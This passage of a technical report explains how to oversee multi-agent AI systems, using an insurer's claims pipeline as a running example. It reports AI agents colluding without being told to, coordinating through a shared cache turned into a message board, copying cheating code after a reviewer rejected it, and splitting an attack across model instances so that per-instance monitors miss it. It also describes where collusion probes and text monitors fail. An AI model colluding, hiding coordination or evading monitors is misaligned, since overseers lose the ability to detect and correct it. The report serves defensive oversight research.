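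Reid and colleagues think such tags would have helped with the AI Village's non-existent contact list, by showing that one of the agents had created the empty file itself. They recommend telling agents to give more weight to verified entries. This instruction may be too weak, given Vaid's finding that agents copied cheating code even after a reviewer had rejected it. Software that withholds unverified entries from the payment agent would be a firmer control.

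The insurer can also label data with where it may be sent. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which agents handle placeholders and never see the data. The records agent might ask the mail agent to send a letter containing the placeholder "medical history of customer 77". Just before the letter leaves, a separate program checks whether the address may receive that information. If so, it fills in the text; otherwise, it blocks the letter. This would stop the leak through combined permissions described earlier, even if both agents had accepted the request.

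Placeholders work only when an agent doesn't need to know the information. The assessment agent can't compare a repair cost with a policy limit if it sees neither. For such work, Reid and colleagues suggest having an agent write a short program to process the data. Another program then runs it, tracks where each value came from and blocks any transfer to a forbidden destination. A filter on outgoing text can serve as a last check, but it may miss private information that an agent has reworded.

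These controls belong mainly in the shared store and in the software that runs the agents. If agents can reach the case file only through an MCP server, the insurer can put the checks in that server. MCP itself now lets a server specify whether the client may share a stored response between users, but it leaves most other decisions about data to the operator.

The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to let one set of such rules work on many of the platforms that run agents. It defines how these platforms can provide hooks, which are points where outside software can inspect an action and apply a rule before the action goes ahead. OWASP (2026) announced in September that the standard had been donated to it.

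### Limiting speed and shutting down

A gateway can enforce rate limits without checking whether a message is correct. It counts how many requests of a given kind an agent has made and delays or refuses any above the limit. MCP now requires two headers (short labels outside the body of a request) that name the type of request and the tool, so a gateway can apply a different limit to each tool without reading the content. Servers must reject a request whose headers don't match its content, so a sender can't avoid a limit by mislabeling a request.

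An automatic pause goes further. If the payment agent usually receives about ten approvals an hour and suddenly receives fifty, the gateway can hold them all until a person has looked. The most that the insurer can lose before someone stops the payments is roughly

L = r × m × t

where r is the rate at which the gateway releases payments, m the largest payment it allows and t the time until someone steps in. With 20 evenly spaced payments an hour, a maximum of 5,000 dollars and a delay of 15 minutes, L is 25,000 dollars. Halving any of the three halves the possible loss. But a rate limit does nothing about a single wrong payment, or about a slow series of them.

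If an orchestrator agent shuts down, the workers it has delegated to may keep running without direction. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass any shutdown signal on to its workers. Because an orchestrator that crashes may never send the signal, they also recommend a time limit after which each worker stops by itself, and caps on the number of workers and the resources they use.

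A2A and MCP each provide a command for cancelling a single task, so an agent that has passed on part of the work must cancel that part separately. In A2A, an operator can list the tasks it is allowed to see, which helps it find work that is still running. MCP removed its equivalent in July 2026 because a server could no longer reliably identify which tasks belonged to which client. An MCP client therefore has to keep its own list.

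Cancelling also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. The insurer can restore an earlier version of a case file, but it may not be able to recover a payment.

### Joining the records from both ends

If the insurer logs only what agents send, it won't know what arrived. A joined log gives each message a number, which the sender and receiver both record with the content and time, so software can compare the two records. A message that appears only in the sender's log got lost or is still waiting to be delivered. One that appears only in the receiver's log may be a forgery. If both logs contain the message but the contents differ, something changed it on the way.

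Even when a pair of records matches, the receiving agent may have acted without the message in its context. Paliskara and colleagues found that requests sent to an agent were often missing from its context when it acted, so the log should also record that context. Reid and colleagues suggest recording what the receiving agent inferred from a message, so that an investigator can tell whether a false statement came from the sender or from the receiver's interpretation. The agent's account of what it inferred may be inaccurate, however, because the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match what it does.

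In longer chains, every step needs a common trace number. MCP's July revision fixed the names of the fields that carry this number. An investigator can now follow one request from the first application through a tool and on to whatever the tool calls, if each part records the number. A2A numbers each task and groups related tasks. But Ghumare notes that when a request crosses from A2A into MCP, each layer usually keeps its own records, and he advises developers to link these records from the start.

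Joined logs belong in the software at both ends, and the protocol should carry the shared numbers that link them. The logs help people find the cause of a problem afterwards, but they can prevent one only if another program reads them in time to act.

### A false claim that passes every check

The insurer's gateway has now stopped an incomplete handoff and refused an excessive delegation on the burst-pipe claim. It is still about to pay the wrong amount. The plumber's paperwork had two pages, a quote for 4,000 dollars and a final bill for 2,500. The intake agent took the figure from the quote and marked it "confirmed". The message to the payment agent contains these fields:

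```json
{
  "message_id": "m-318",
  "task_id": "t-88",
  "from": "assessment",
  "to": "payment",
  "operation": "pay_claim",
  "claim_id": "C-2041",
  "amount": 4000,
  "cost_status": "confirmed",
  "evidence": ["plumber-1"],
  "authority": "auth-512"
}
```

| Check | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every field has a permitted value | Pass |
| Sender | The signature belongs to the assessment agent | Pass |
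| Authority | The payment is for C-2041 and no more than 4,000 dollars | Pass |
| Origin of the data | The figure comes from a document by the plumber | Pass |
| Data flow | The payment agent may receive claim amounts | Pass |
| Rate | This is the ninth payment in the past hour | Pass |
| Joined logs | Both ends recorded the same message | Pass |

All these results are correct. The figure did come from the plumber's document, but from the wrong page. The authority check relied on the error, because the insurer's software set the limit at the "confirmed" cost. Several of the checks depend on the same entry, so passing all seven is much weaker evidence than it looks.

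Catching this mistake requires comparing the entry with the document. The insurer could have a second model read the paperwork without seeing the first model's answer, though similar models may make the same mistake. It could also check the final payment against the original documents, in line with Reid and colleagues' suggestion to test a system's output against the user's original task. These are checks on an agent's work or on the outcome, and the insurer would need them however well it controlled its communication paths.

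### How much the controls help, and what they cost

Few studies measure how well these controls work. Paliskara and colleagues still provide the clearest measurement. They required agents to read pending messages before checkout, which made more orders match the user's request. Barrak's gains with structured handoffs came alongside other changes, so they don't show how much the handoffs helped on their own.

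The advice on signed messages, narrower delegation, origin tags, rate limits, joined logs and shutdown signals is based on experience in other areas of computer security and on reasoning about how agents fail. Reid and colleagues count structured handoffs among the "highest-leverage technical investments" for agents inside one organisation. They cite figures for how often communication between agents fails, but none for how much the handoffs reduce those failures. OWASP's list likewise recommends protections without showing how many attacks they would prevent.

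The delays and wrong refusals that checks would cause are also uncertain. A program can compare fields or verify a signature much faster than a language model can write a reply, so these checks probably add little delay. Using another model as a judge adds a model call to every handoff, and waiting for a person can take hours. If each of three checks wrongly stops 1% of valid messages, and the errors are independent, about 3% of claims will be wrongly stopped at least once. At 1,000 claims a day, an agent or a person would have to sort out roughly 30.

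### Deciding what a person should review

Human review is the most flexible check and often the slowest. Suppose each of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims involves three handoffs, and a reviewer needs six minutes per handoff. Someone reviewing five hours a day can check 50 handoffs, so the insurer would need 60 reviewers to check all 3,000. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a constant stream of requests start to trust the system too much or approve by reflex, so even 60 reviewers might not catch much.

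They recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. A person should review actions that have a large effect, are hard to reverse, involve outsiders, are unlike earlier cases, or come from an agent with low confidence in its answer. For the insurer, this could look as follows:

| Exchange | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intake corrects a missing policy number | Automatic rule | Easy to check and reverse |
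| Assessment approves 300 dollars to an account the insurer has paid before | Automatic rule | Small amount, familiar recipient |
| Assessment approves 8,000 dollars | Person | Above the payment agent's limit |
| A customer's agent asks to change the bank account for a payment | Person | Comes from outside and may be impossible to reverse |
| Records asks mail to send medical details to a new address | Person | Nobody can take back a disclosure |

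If these rules send 90 exchanges a day to people, the work takes nine hours. Two reviewers with ten hours between them can do it, but if one is ill, the other can check only 50, leaving 40 unchecked. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load in advance and monitoring how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agents. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down or pause less important agents, or the organisation should add reviewers. Otherwise, the reviewers will probably keep up by reading less carefully.

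Reviewers also need the right information. When an A2A request for approval travels up a chain of agents, AGNTCY wants the person to see both the goal they originally set and the specific action an agent is asking to take. A reviewer would find "Pay 4,000 dollars" hard to judge without knowing what the claim was for. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a standard summary of each handoff, with the sender, receiver, task and relevant context. Reviewers then wouldn't have to read everything the agents wrote, but on the burst-pipe claim, the summary would repeat the false 4,000. They also need a link to the plumber's paperwork and enough time to read it.

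Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues list the powers to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to a tool and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. They also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

To test whether reviewers notice mistakes, the insurer can mix seeded errors, cases it knows to be wrong, into the real requests. For example, it could add a copy of the burst-pipe claim with the quote entered in place of the bill. The insurer has to make sure approving a seeded case doesn't send any money. It then counts how many of these cases the reviewers catch.

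Suppose the reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, or 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. If they found 14 real errors in the same period, a rough estimate of the total is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20, which means they missed about six. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as the seeded ones. The insurer can only seed the kinds of error it has thought of, so the estimate is likely to undercount missed errors of other kinds.

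Reid and colleagues also suggest having people examine old cases with plenty of time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. If reviewers find the misread bill when given half an hour but miss it when given six minutes, the insurer should reduce their workload before adding another check to the path.

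## Can monitoring detect coordination that nobody designed?

The insurer can train its reviewers to catch a misread bill by showing them an example. Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that nobody designed and that no single agent's record shows. Training reviewers to catch it is harder, because there may be no single message they could call wrong.

Coordination that nobody designed has already happened on a large scale. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents found one another through a shared software cache and turned part of it into a message board. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board in a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

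### Why a suspicious pattern is hard to see

Evidence of coordination is usually spread over several agents' records. In the arithmetic experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, one agent saved the number 34, another saved 39, and each read the other's entry. In the original version of the experiment, a second model rated every step for an operator display and never raised an alert, which was correct because the tasks were harmless. But the individual steps would have looked much the same if the two numbers had been halves of an access code.

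A monitor also needs a baseline for normal behaviour. The insurer can count how often its assessment agent approves claims, but it may not know how often the actions of five honest agents would match by chance. The baseline also changes whenever the insurer edits a prompt, switches models or receives a different mix of claims.

Agents built on one model also make coordination harder to detect because they can act alike without coordinating, as when two agents in the arithmetic experiment both called an entry "eighth_term". Such coincidences can make up most of the apparent cases. When a second researcher rebuilt the experiment with new wording, agents read one another's entries in 17 of 50 runs with GPT-5 nano. Only 2 of those 17 runs still counted after the researchers excluded entries whose names the reading agent had already used.

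### A measure of joint behaviour

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents the most developed proposal for measuring emergent coordination. It tests whether the agents' actions taken together predict what the group will do next better than they do separately, and it doesn't use transcripts.

The basic quantity is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables X and Y, it is

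I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where the sum runs over every combination of values and p is probability. If X and Y are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. If X is a fair coin toss and Y always copies it, the mutual information is one bit.

Synergy is information that two sources provide only in combination. Suppose two agents each choose "high" or "low" at random, and an alarm sounds if their choices differ. Knowing one agent's choice tells us nothing about the alarm, but knowing both settles the matter, so the pair provides one bit of synergy. Redundancy is the opposite case, in which either agent alone would provide the same information. For agents i and j and a target T, the total splits into four parts:

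I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S

Uᵢ and Uⱼ are what each agent alone provides, R is the redundancy and S the synergy.

Riedl builds three tests from these ideas. The first, emergence capacity, takes the next actions of the same two agents as T, calculates S for every pair in the group, and reports the median. The second, the practical criterion, uses a number V that describes the whole group:

S_macro = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

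Here t is the current round and k runs over the agents. A positive score means that the group's current state predicts its next state better than the sum of the individual agents' contributions. The third test measures how well three agents jointly predict the next V, and how much this improves on the best pair among them.

The second test has an important weakness, which is that it can miss coordination among agents that all behave alike. If ten agents move in perfect lockstep, any one of them completely predicts the group's next state. The first term is then one bit and the sum is ten, so the score is −9, which would make the group look like the reverse of an emergent one.

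### The guessing game

Riedl tried the tests on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a number game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

If every agent follows the same sensible strategy, the group usually gets stuck. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 137. All ten guess 25, the middle of the range, and the total of 250 is too high. They keep halving the range, guessing 12, 18, 15, 13 and then 14, but 13 gives a total of 130 (too low) and 14 gives 140 (too high). With these two guesses, they can reach 137 only if seven agents say 14 and three say 13, so they have to start behaving differently from one another.

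Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. Agents in the first condition received only the game's instructions. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, job and personality. The third added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess.

Short records can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each group's score with scores from scrambled copies of its own data. One scramble swapped guesses among agents within a round, which keeps the total but destroys any lasting roles. Another moved blocks of rounds to different times, which breaks up longer patterns of agents adjusting to one another. Riedl also checked the results against simulated agents that follow the halving strategy mechanically and can't coordinate.

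| Result | Instructions only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with statistically significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Typical practical-criterion score, after correcting for chance | Above zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's next error | No clear sign | No clear sign | Yes |

Riedl concludes that groups of language models can have structure that their members lack, and that prompts can change its form. In the third condition, agents took on more distinct roles and aligned more closely with the group's goal, but success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

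The evidence is much stronger for the whole collection of groups than for any one of them. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, no more than expected by chance. The result was highly significant only when Riedl combined the p-values of many groups, either all 600 or the 200 in each condition. Some findings also depend on how the data are prepared. The main analysis reduces each guess to one of two levels. With three levels and the mechanical agents as the baseline, emergence capacity was significant only in the third condition. Among four other models, the combined test of the practical criterion was significant for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3, but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

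*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) supports using this kind of test when researchers claim that a team is more than the sum of its parts, which is reasonable. But the measure is poorly suited to serve as an alarm for a single group at work. It needs many rounds of comparable data, and someone has to choose V. It also doesn't show whether the coordination is harmful or whether anyone intended it. Agents in the guessing game were supposed to coordinate, but agents that had learned to split a large payment into sums below a reporting limit could produce a similar score. Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since very simple systems can show it too.

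The insurer could still use the measure before launch. It could run its agents through several hundred simulated months, take the daily gap between actual and correct payouts as V, and see whether the score changes after a new prompt or model. A change wouldn't prove there was a problem, but it would give an investigator a starting point. The agents in Riedl's game never exchanged messages and were connected only by the feedback on the group total, so a message log would have been empty.

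### Auditing actions as well as words

Collusion is easier to recognise if the auditor knows what the agents should have done. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built cooperative tasks (assigning software tickets, transferring hospital patients and scheduling meetings) for which they could calculate a good joint result. They gave two agents a private channel and compared the outcome with runs in which all agents shared one public channel.

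They measured the agents' actions by regret, which is how much more an agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is

mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the coalition

If the two agents with the private channel each fell one point short of their best result and the others each fell five short, the advantage would be four points. A separate model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

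The researchers tested 19 models, with and without an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward:

| Change from the runs without a private channel | No instruction | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the first column as a sign of unprompted collusion, much of it hidden from the judge. The increase in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence on its own, because if each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, at least 11 would rise about a third of the time. An increase also needn't involve bad behaviour. In one private message the researchers quote, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and proposes that the pair avoid duplicating work. Two agents with an extra channel may do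 better just because they can plan more, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication.

The audit gives better evidence that what agents say can differ from what they do. Some agents planned to collude but then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across models, the judge's scores had a weak negative correlation with the coalition advantage, so neither measure could replace the other.

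An overseer who looks only at total performance can also miss collusion. In the hospital task, when coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources were told to favour themselves, they usually came out ahead while the system's overall result stayed close to normal. Nakamura and colleagues recommend closer monitoring of agents with this much control. They also found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion.

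Colosseum is mainly a way to test agents before deployment. The auditor already knows which agents might form a coalition and what a good result looks like. The main results include no false-alarm rate, so they don't show how well the method would monitor ordinary work.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Some researchers instead use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees of four agents, in which some members had secret instructions to push for a bad option. They used the probes to score each agent, then combined the scores for each committee. The best ways of combining scores separated colluding committees from honest ones almost perfectly.

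Much of that success may have come from detecting the instruction to collude, whether or not the agent followed it. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) noticed that every colluder in such tests had received this instruction and no honest agent had. They therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The published probe method could not tell colluders from refusers. A second published detector, which they rebuilt, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

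Mohsin and Rahman's main test had 1,000 episodes with attempted collusion and 1,900 without. In each episode, three to eight agents talked for four rounds and then voted. The test measured how many attempts each monitor caught before the vote, with the threshold set so that 1% of the episodes without attempted collusion caused a false alarm.

| Monitor | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
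| Published probe method | 6% |
| Models that read the conversation | 10–25% |
| Trained text classifiers | 18–20% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions to join or refuse, plus examples of honest agents | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers and other lookalikes as counterexamples | 86% |

The probe with the 86% rate also relied mostly on the instruction to collude. Given one colluder and one refuser, it scored the colluder higher almost every time. After the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text, it did so only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe with the 45% rate is closer to what an overseer wants, because it learned mainly from agents that had received the same instruction and differed only in what they decided. Trained on those agents alone, it caught 19% of attempts. Adding examples of agents that had never received the instruction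 raised this to 45%. Its worst false alarms were for agents that coordinated honestly in private.

Timing can also inflate results. A rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option separated successful collusion from honest episodes almost perfectly after the vote, but caught nothing before it. The text monitors often had little evidence to use, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman also built a classifier that had data on what every agent had argued for in every round, but it caught only 5% of attempts.

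Results from planted instructions are an uncertain guide to coordination that nobody designed. Rose and colleagues' probes only partly succeeded at detecting collusion that had arisen without instructions. In one of these settings, the agents put their coordination into words in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on a different collection, in which the agents colluded openly. It did no better than chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts did well. A monitor that works for one kind of emergent collusion may therefore fail on another, and an operator may not know in advance which kind to expect.

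Probes also need access to every agent's activations. The insurer couldn't use them on a customer's agent or on a model it reaches only through a supplier's interface.

### Most alerts can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts when the harm it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose the insurer's agents exchange 9,500 messages a day, and 0.1% of them, or 9.5 on average, are part of harmful coordination. If a monitor flags 90% of the harmful messages and 2% of the others, it will raise about 9 real alerts and 190 false ones a day.

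The share of alerts that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the proportion of messages that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here it is 4.3%. A reviewer who can examine 50 alerts a day would have company, because the insurer would need four such reviewers, and each would see about two real cases a day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%. At 0.1% false alarms, Mohsin and Rahman's decision-based probe caught only 24% of attempts.

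Judging whole episodes can help a great deal, because harmful episodes are less rare than harmful messages. Suppose the 9,500 messages belong to 500 claims, with 19 messages each, and every affected claim contains two harmful messages. On average, 4.75 claims a day then involve harmful coordination, which is almost 1% of claims, compared with 0.1% of messages.

| What triggers an alert | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
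|---|---|---|---|
| One suspicious message | 8.6 | 189.8 | 4% |
| A claim with at least one suspicious message | 4.7 | 157.9 | 3% |
| A claim with at least two suspicious messages | 4.1 | 27.1 | 13% |
| A whole claim, with 90% detection and 2% false alarms | 4.3 | 9.9 | 30% |
| A whole claim, with 45% detection and 1% false alarms | 2.1 | 5.0 | 30% |

The second and third rows assume the monitor's errors on different messages are independent. Grouping messages by claim and flagging any claim with one suspicious message gives slightly worse results, because an honest claim has 19 chances to cause a false alarm. Requiring two suspicious messages sharply reduces false alerts and misses few real cases. The last two rows assume a monitor can judge a claim as a whole. The final row uses the rates of Mohsin and Rahman's decision-based probe, which would miss more than half of the harmful claims.

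The improvement depends on how the harm is distributed. If all 19 messages in a harmful claim were part of the scheme, the same 9.5 harmful messages a day would mean only one harmful claim every two days. A monitor with 90% detection and 2% false alarms would then raise about ten alerts a day instead of 198, but still only 4.3% of them would be real. Reviewers would have much less work, but they would go days without seeing a real case, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

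An insurer also can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured in one setting will hold in another. Mohsin and Rahman took a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on committee votes and applied it to code reviews, where it gave 2.5%. A threshold set the same way on code reviews gave 4% on committee votes. They could correct this with records of honest work on the new task, but an insurer would have to know that the work in its records was honest.

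### Adding up weak evidence

An overseer who waits until a claim closes may be too late to stop the payment. Rose and colleagues describe a way to accumulate evidence during an episode without raising more false alarms each time the monitor looks. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, in each round t, multiplies it by a new piece of evidence Eₜ:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × Eₜ

Eₜ is above 1 if the round looks more like collusion and below 1 if it looks less like it. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole episode. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100. Three rounds with values of 4, 5 and 6 give W = 4 × 5 × 6 = 120, which triggers an alarm although each value is far below 100.

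The guarantee holds however long the monitor watches, but only if Eₜ averages no more than 1 in honest rounds, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The monitor's designer has to establish this from examples of honest behaviour. If two honest agents always become more alike towards the end of a claim, and the designer overlooked that, the score will climb even though nothing is wrong.

Rose and colleagues also show that no single way of combining the evidence suits every case. The monitor should look for the highest reading if agents collude rarely but leave a strong sign when they do, and add up all the readings if they collude constantly but leave a faint sign each time. An overseer who doesn't know what form the coordination will take may need both tests, and each additional test needs its own allowance for false alarms.

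### When the messages stop making sense

Monitoring agents by reading their messages works only if the messages are legible, meaning that someone outside the group can understand what they mean and what they will lead to. Agents that work together for a long time could drift away from ordinary language without intending to hide anything. "C-2041 cf per pl-1, go" might be clear to the insurer's payment agent but meaningless to a reviewer. Messages can also carry content hidden from an ordinary reader.

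Even a change in writing style may affect a monitor. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely in the private channels that Nakamura and colleagues examined, and the judge's collusion score for it did not change. Models whose scores rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were wordier and more willing to coordinate. The terse agents may have colluded less, or they may have given the judge less evidence.

To measure legibility directly, the insurer could give a reviewer 100 messages each month, without the agents' private notes, and ask what the receiving agent did after each one. If the reviewer is right 90 times in January and 60 times in June, the messages have probably become harder to follow, although the agents' work may also have become less predictable. Structured handoffs slow this drift because they fix the meaning of each field. They help less with messages in a shared notebook, where agents can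 write in any format.

An overseer can read every message and still miss coordination if the reasoning is split between agents. In the arithmetic experiment, neither "C_A = 39" nor "C_B = 34" shows what the number is for. An overseer has to read both tasks and both answers to see that two agents have combined their results. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues (2026), who divided an attack among several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. A common trace number on every step would give the insurer that information for planned work, but it would not link two agents that had found each other through a forgotten cache.

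### Blame when no step is decisive

After finding harmful coordination, an overseer needs to work out which agents and which people caused it, a task called attribution. Researchers who study failed agent runs usually look for a decisive error, which *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines as a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The paper allows for several such steps in one run and takes the earliest as the root cause.

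That works fairly well for a pipeline. If the insurer's intake agent enters the wrong repair cost, correcting the entry would fix the payment. Having the assessment agent check the entry might also fix it, so choosing the earlier step as the cause is mostly a convention. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also accepts that several steps can meet the test, although its method still looks for one.

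In other cases, no step counts as a decisive error by the test above. Suppose five agents vote on a suspicious claim, three votes are enough to pay it, and all five wrongly vote yes. Changing any one vote leaves four in favour, so the insurer still pays.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. If the agents vote one after another and can't change their votes, that step is the third yes vote. This answer isn't very satisfying, because the third agent gets the blame for its place in the voting order even if all five read the same document and made the same mistake.

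It's more informative to ask which combinations of changes would have prevented the payment. Changing any three of the five votes would have been enough, which gives ten combinations, and each agent appears in six of them. The agents are equally responsible, so singling one out would be arbitrary. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a standard formula that covers one agent and one step, but notes that researchers can extend it to several interacting causes. *ASCon* (2026) already lets the correct answer include several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps.

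Scores for automatic failure attribution can be misleading for a related reason. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) separates finding the right step from finding the right agent. If three agents take ten steps each, a random guess picks the right agent a third of the time but the right step only once in thirty. A tool can therefore score fairly well at naming agents but give an engineer little help in finding the error.

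Testing any of these causes means running the episode again with something changed, and language models don't behave identically each time. The insurer might rerun a bad claim 100 times in each of four versions:

| Version | Wrong payments in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 80 |
| Intake agent's message corrected | 60 |
| Records agent's message corrected | 60 |
| Both messages corrected | 5 |

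Correcting only one of the two messages prevents 20 wrong payments, but correcting both prevents 75. Most of the harm comes from these two messages, and each can keep the failure going without the other, so reporting the effect of correcting just one would understate that message's importance. Rerunning an episode with corrected messages is often impractical when it involved outside agents or a database that has since changed. Rose and colleagues faced the same difficulty in defining collusion. They would have preferred to require proof that communication caused the harmful actions, but settled for evidence that the agents had communicated and then acted harmfully.

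Sometimes agents coordinate because of how the system was set up, not because of anything an agent did. In the earlier experiment with groups of nine, the agents crowded onto one option because everyone in a group had received the same number, and whoever assigned the numbers could have prevented it. If the five voting agents all run on one model, the insurer may do more to fix the problem by switching two of them to different models than by working out which agent to blame.

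## Who can oversee a path that crosses organisations?

The insurer can rerun a bad claim or switch two of its agents to different models because it controls every agent involved. It loses that control when the other end of a path belongs to another company. Each company logs what its own agents do, and usually can't read the other's logs or inspect its agents. Unless someone has arranged to join the two sets of records, nobody sees both ends. Reid and colleagues regard this as normal between organisations.

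Mistakes also become harder to undo. If the insurer's agent orders a repair by mistake, the repairer may have bought the materials before anyone notices. The insurer then has to rely on goodwill, a contract or the courts, all of which work far more slowly than agents do.

### Three tiers

Reid and colleagues sort interactions between agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds both sides. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or a platform sets. In open environments, the two sides share no rules or authority.

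| Tier | What an overseer can see | What it can require | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Every agent, and every path it has chosen to log | Any rule it can build into its agents and software | Any agent, or the whole system |
| Federated governance | Its own agents, and whatever the agreement makes others share | What the members have accepted, such as message formats, joint tests and incident reports | Its own agents, while a platform operator may be able to suspend anyone's |
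| Open environment | Its own agents, and the messages they exchange with outsiders | Nothing, except as a condition of dealing with it | Its own side of the exchange |

Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a shared framework.

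A tier describes an interaction, so one company can operate in all three at once. A boundary between organisations can also fall inside a company, because Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organisation if it governs its own agents. Buying an agent from a supplier doesn't by itself change the tier, because they treat the customer and the supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

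An interaction can change tier without the company noticing. If a customer who used to type messages to the insurer's intake agent gets an AI assistant to do it, the insurer's code, permissions and web form all stay the same, but the insurer no longer controls every agent in the system. Although Allianz runs all seven agents in its Project Nemo, Reid and colleagues list the project under federated governance because trusted customers, or their AI browsers, may connect to such a service after accepting its terms. If a business can't identify the customer, or can't rely on them to keep to the terms, the interaction belongs in the open tier.

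The insurer's old tests may then be of little use, because it probably tested the intake agent with people, who write one claim and wait. An agent could submit fifty versions of a claim to find out which wording gets approved. The insurer could offer agents a separate channel, but it can't make them use it. Capable agents are also getting better at solving the puzzles meant to tell people from machines. The insurer would be safer assuming that any message from outside may come from an agent.

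### The burst pipe, with outsiders

As long as the burst-pipe claim stays among the insurer's own agents, the insurer holds all the logs, can halt the payment at any point, and answers to the customer if it gets the claim wrong.

Now suppose the plumbing firm has its own agent, and both companies join a platform for insurance repairs. The firm's agent reports 4,000 dollars with the status "final". The firm uses that word for a quote it won't revise, but the insurer's assessment agent treats the amount as the final bill. The real bill is 2,500 dollars, so the insurer pays 1,500 dollars too much. The message had the right format and came from the right sender. Reid and colleagues use the term "semantic divergence" for this problem, where two organisations fill in the same field but mean different things by it.

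Three parties hold parts of the record. The insurer's log records how its agent read the message, the plumbing firm's log records that the figure came from a quote, and the platform may have a copy of the message itself. Either company can halt the exchange by stopping its own agent, and the platform can suspend both. The platform's terms should determine who bears the 1,500 dollar loss. They could also prevent the loss by defining "final", or by requiring both agents to restate a deal in full before it takes effect, since "4,000 for completed work" would not match "4,000 quoted". A waiting period before payments clear would give a person time to notice the mistake.

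The pipe also leaked into the flat below. An agent writes to the insurer on behalf of the neighbour, who isn't a customer and hasn't agreed to any terms. It asks for 3,000 dollars for a damaged ceiling and attaches photographs and an invoice from a repairer the insurer doesn't know. The insurer has a log of its own side of the conversation. Any other log might be on the neighbour's laptop or with a software company, or might not exist. The insurer can stop the exchange by refusing to reply, but the same agent can come back under another name. If the claim is false, the person behind it can in principle be held responsible, but the insurer has to find them first and will probably bear the loss itself. If the claim is genuine and the insurer's agent wrongly rejects it, the neighbour can still claim against the policyholder and, through the policyholder's cover, the insurer.

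The insurer might look up the unknown repairer and find forty good reviews from other agents. One agent could have written all forty under different names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, in which investigators could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. If the reviews showed which person or company was behind each agent, the insurer could count forty reviews from one source as one.

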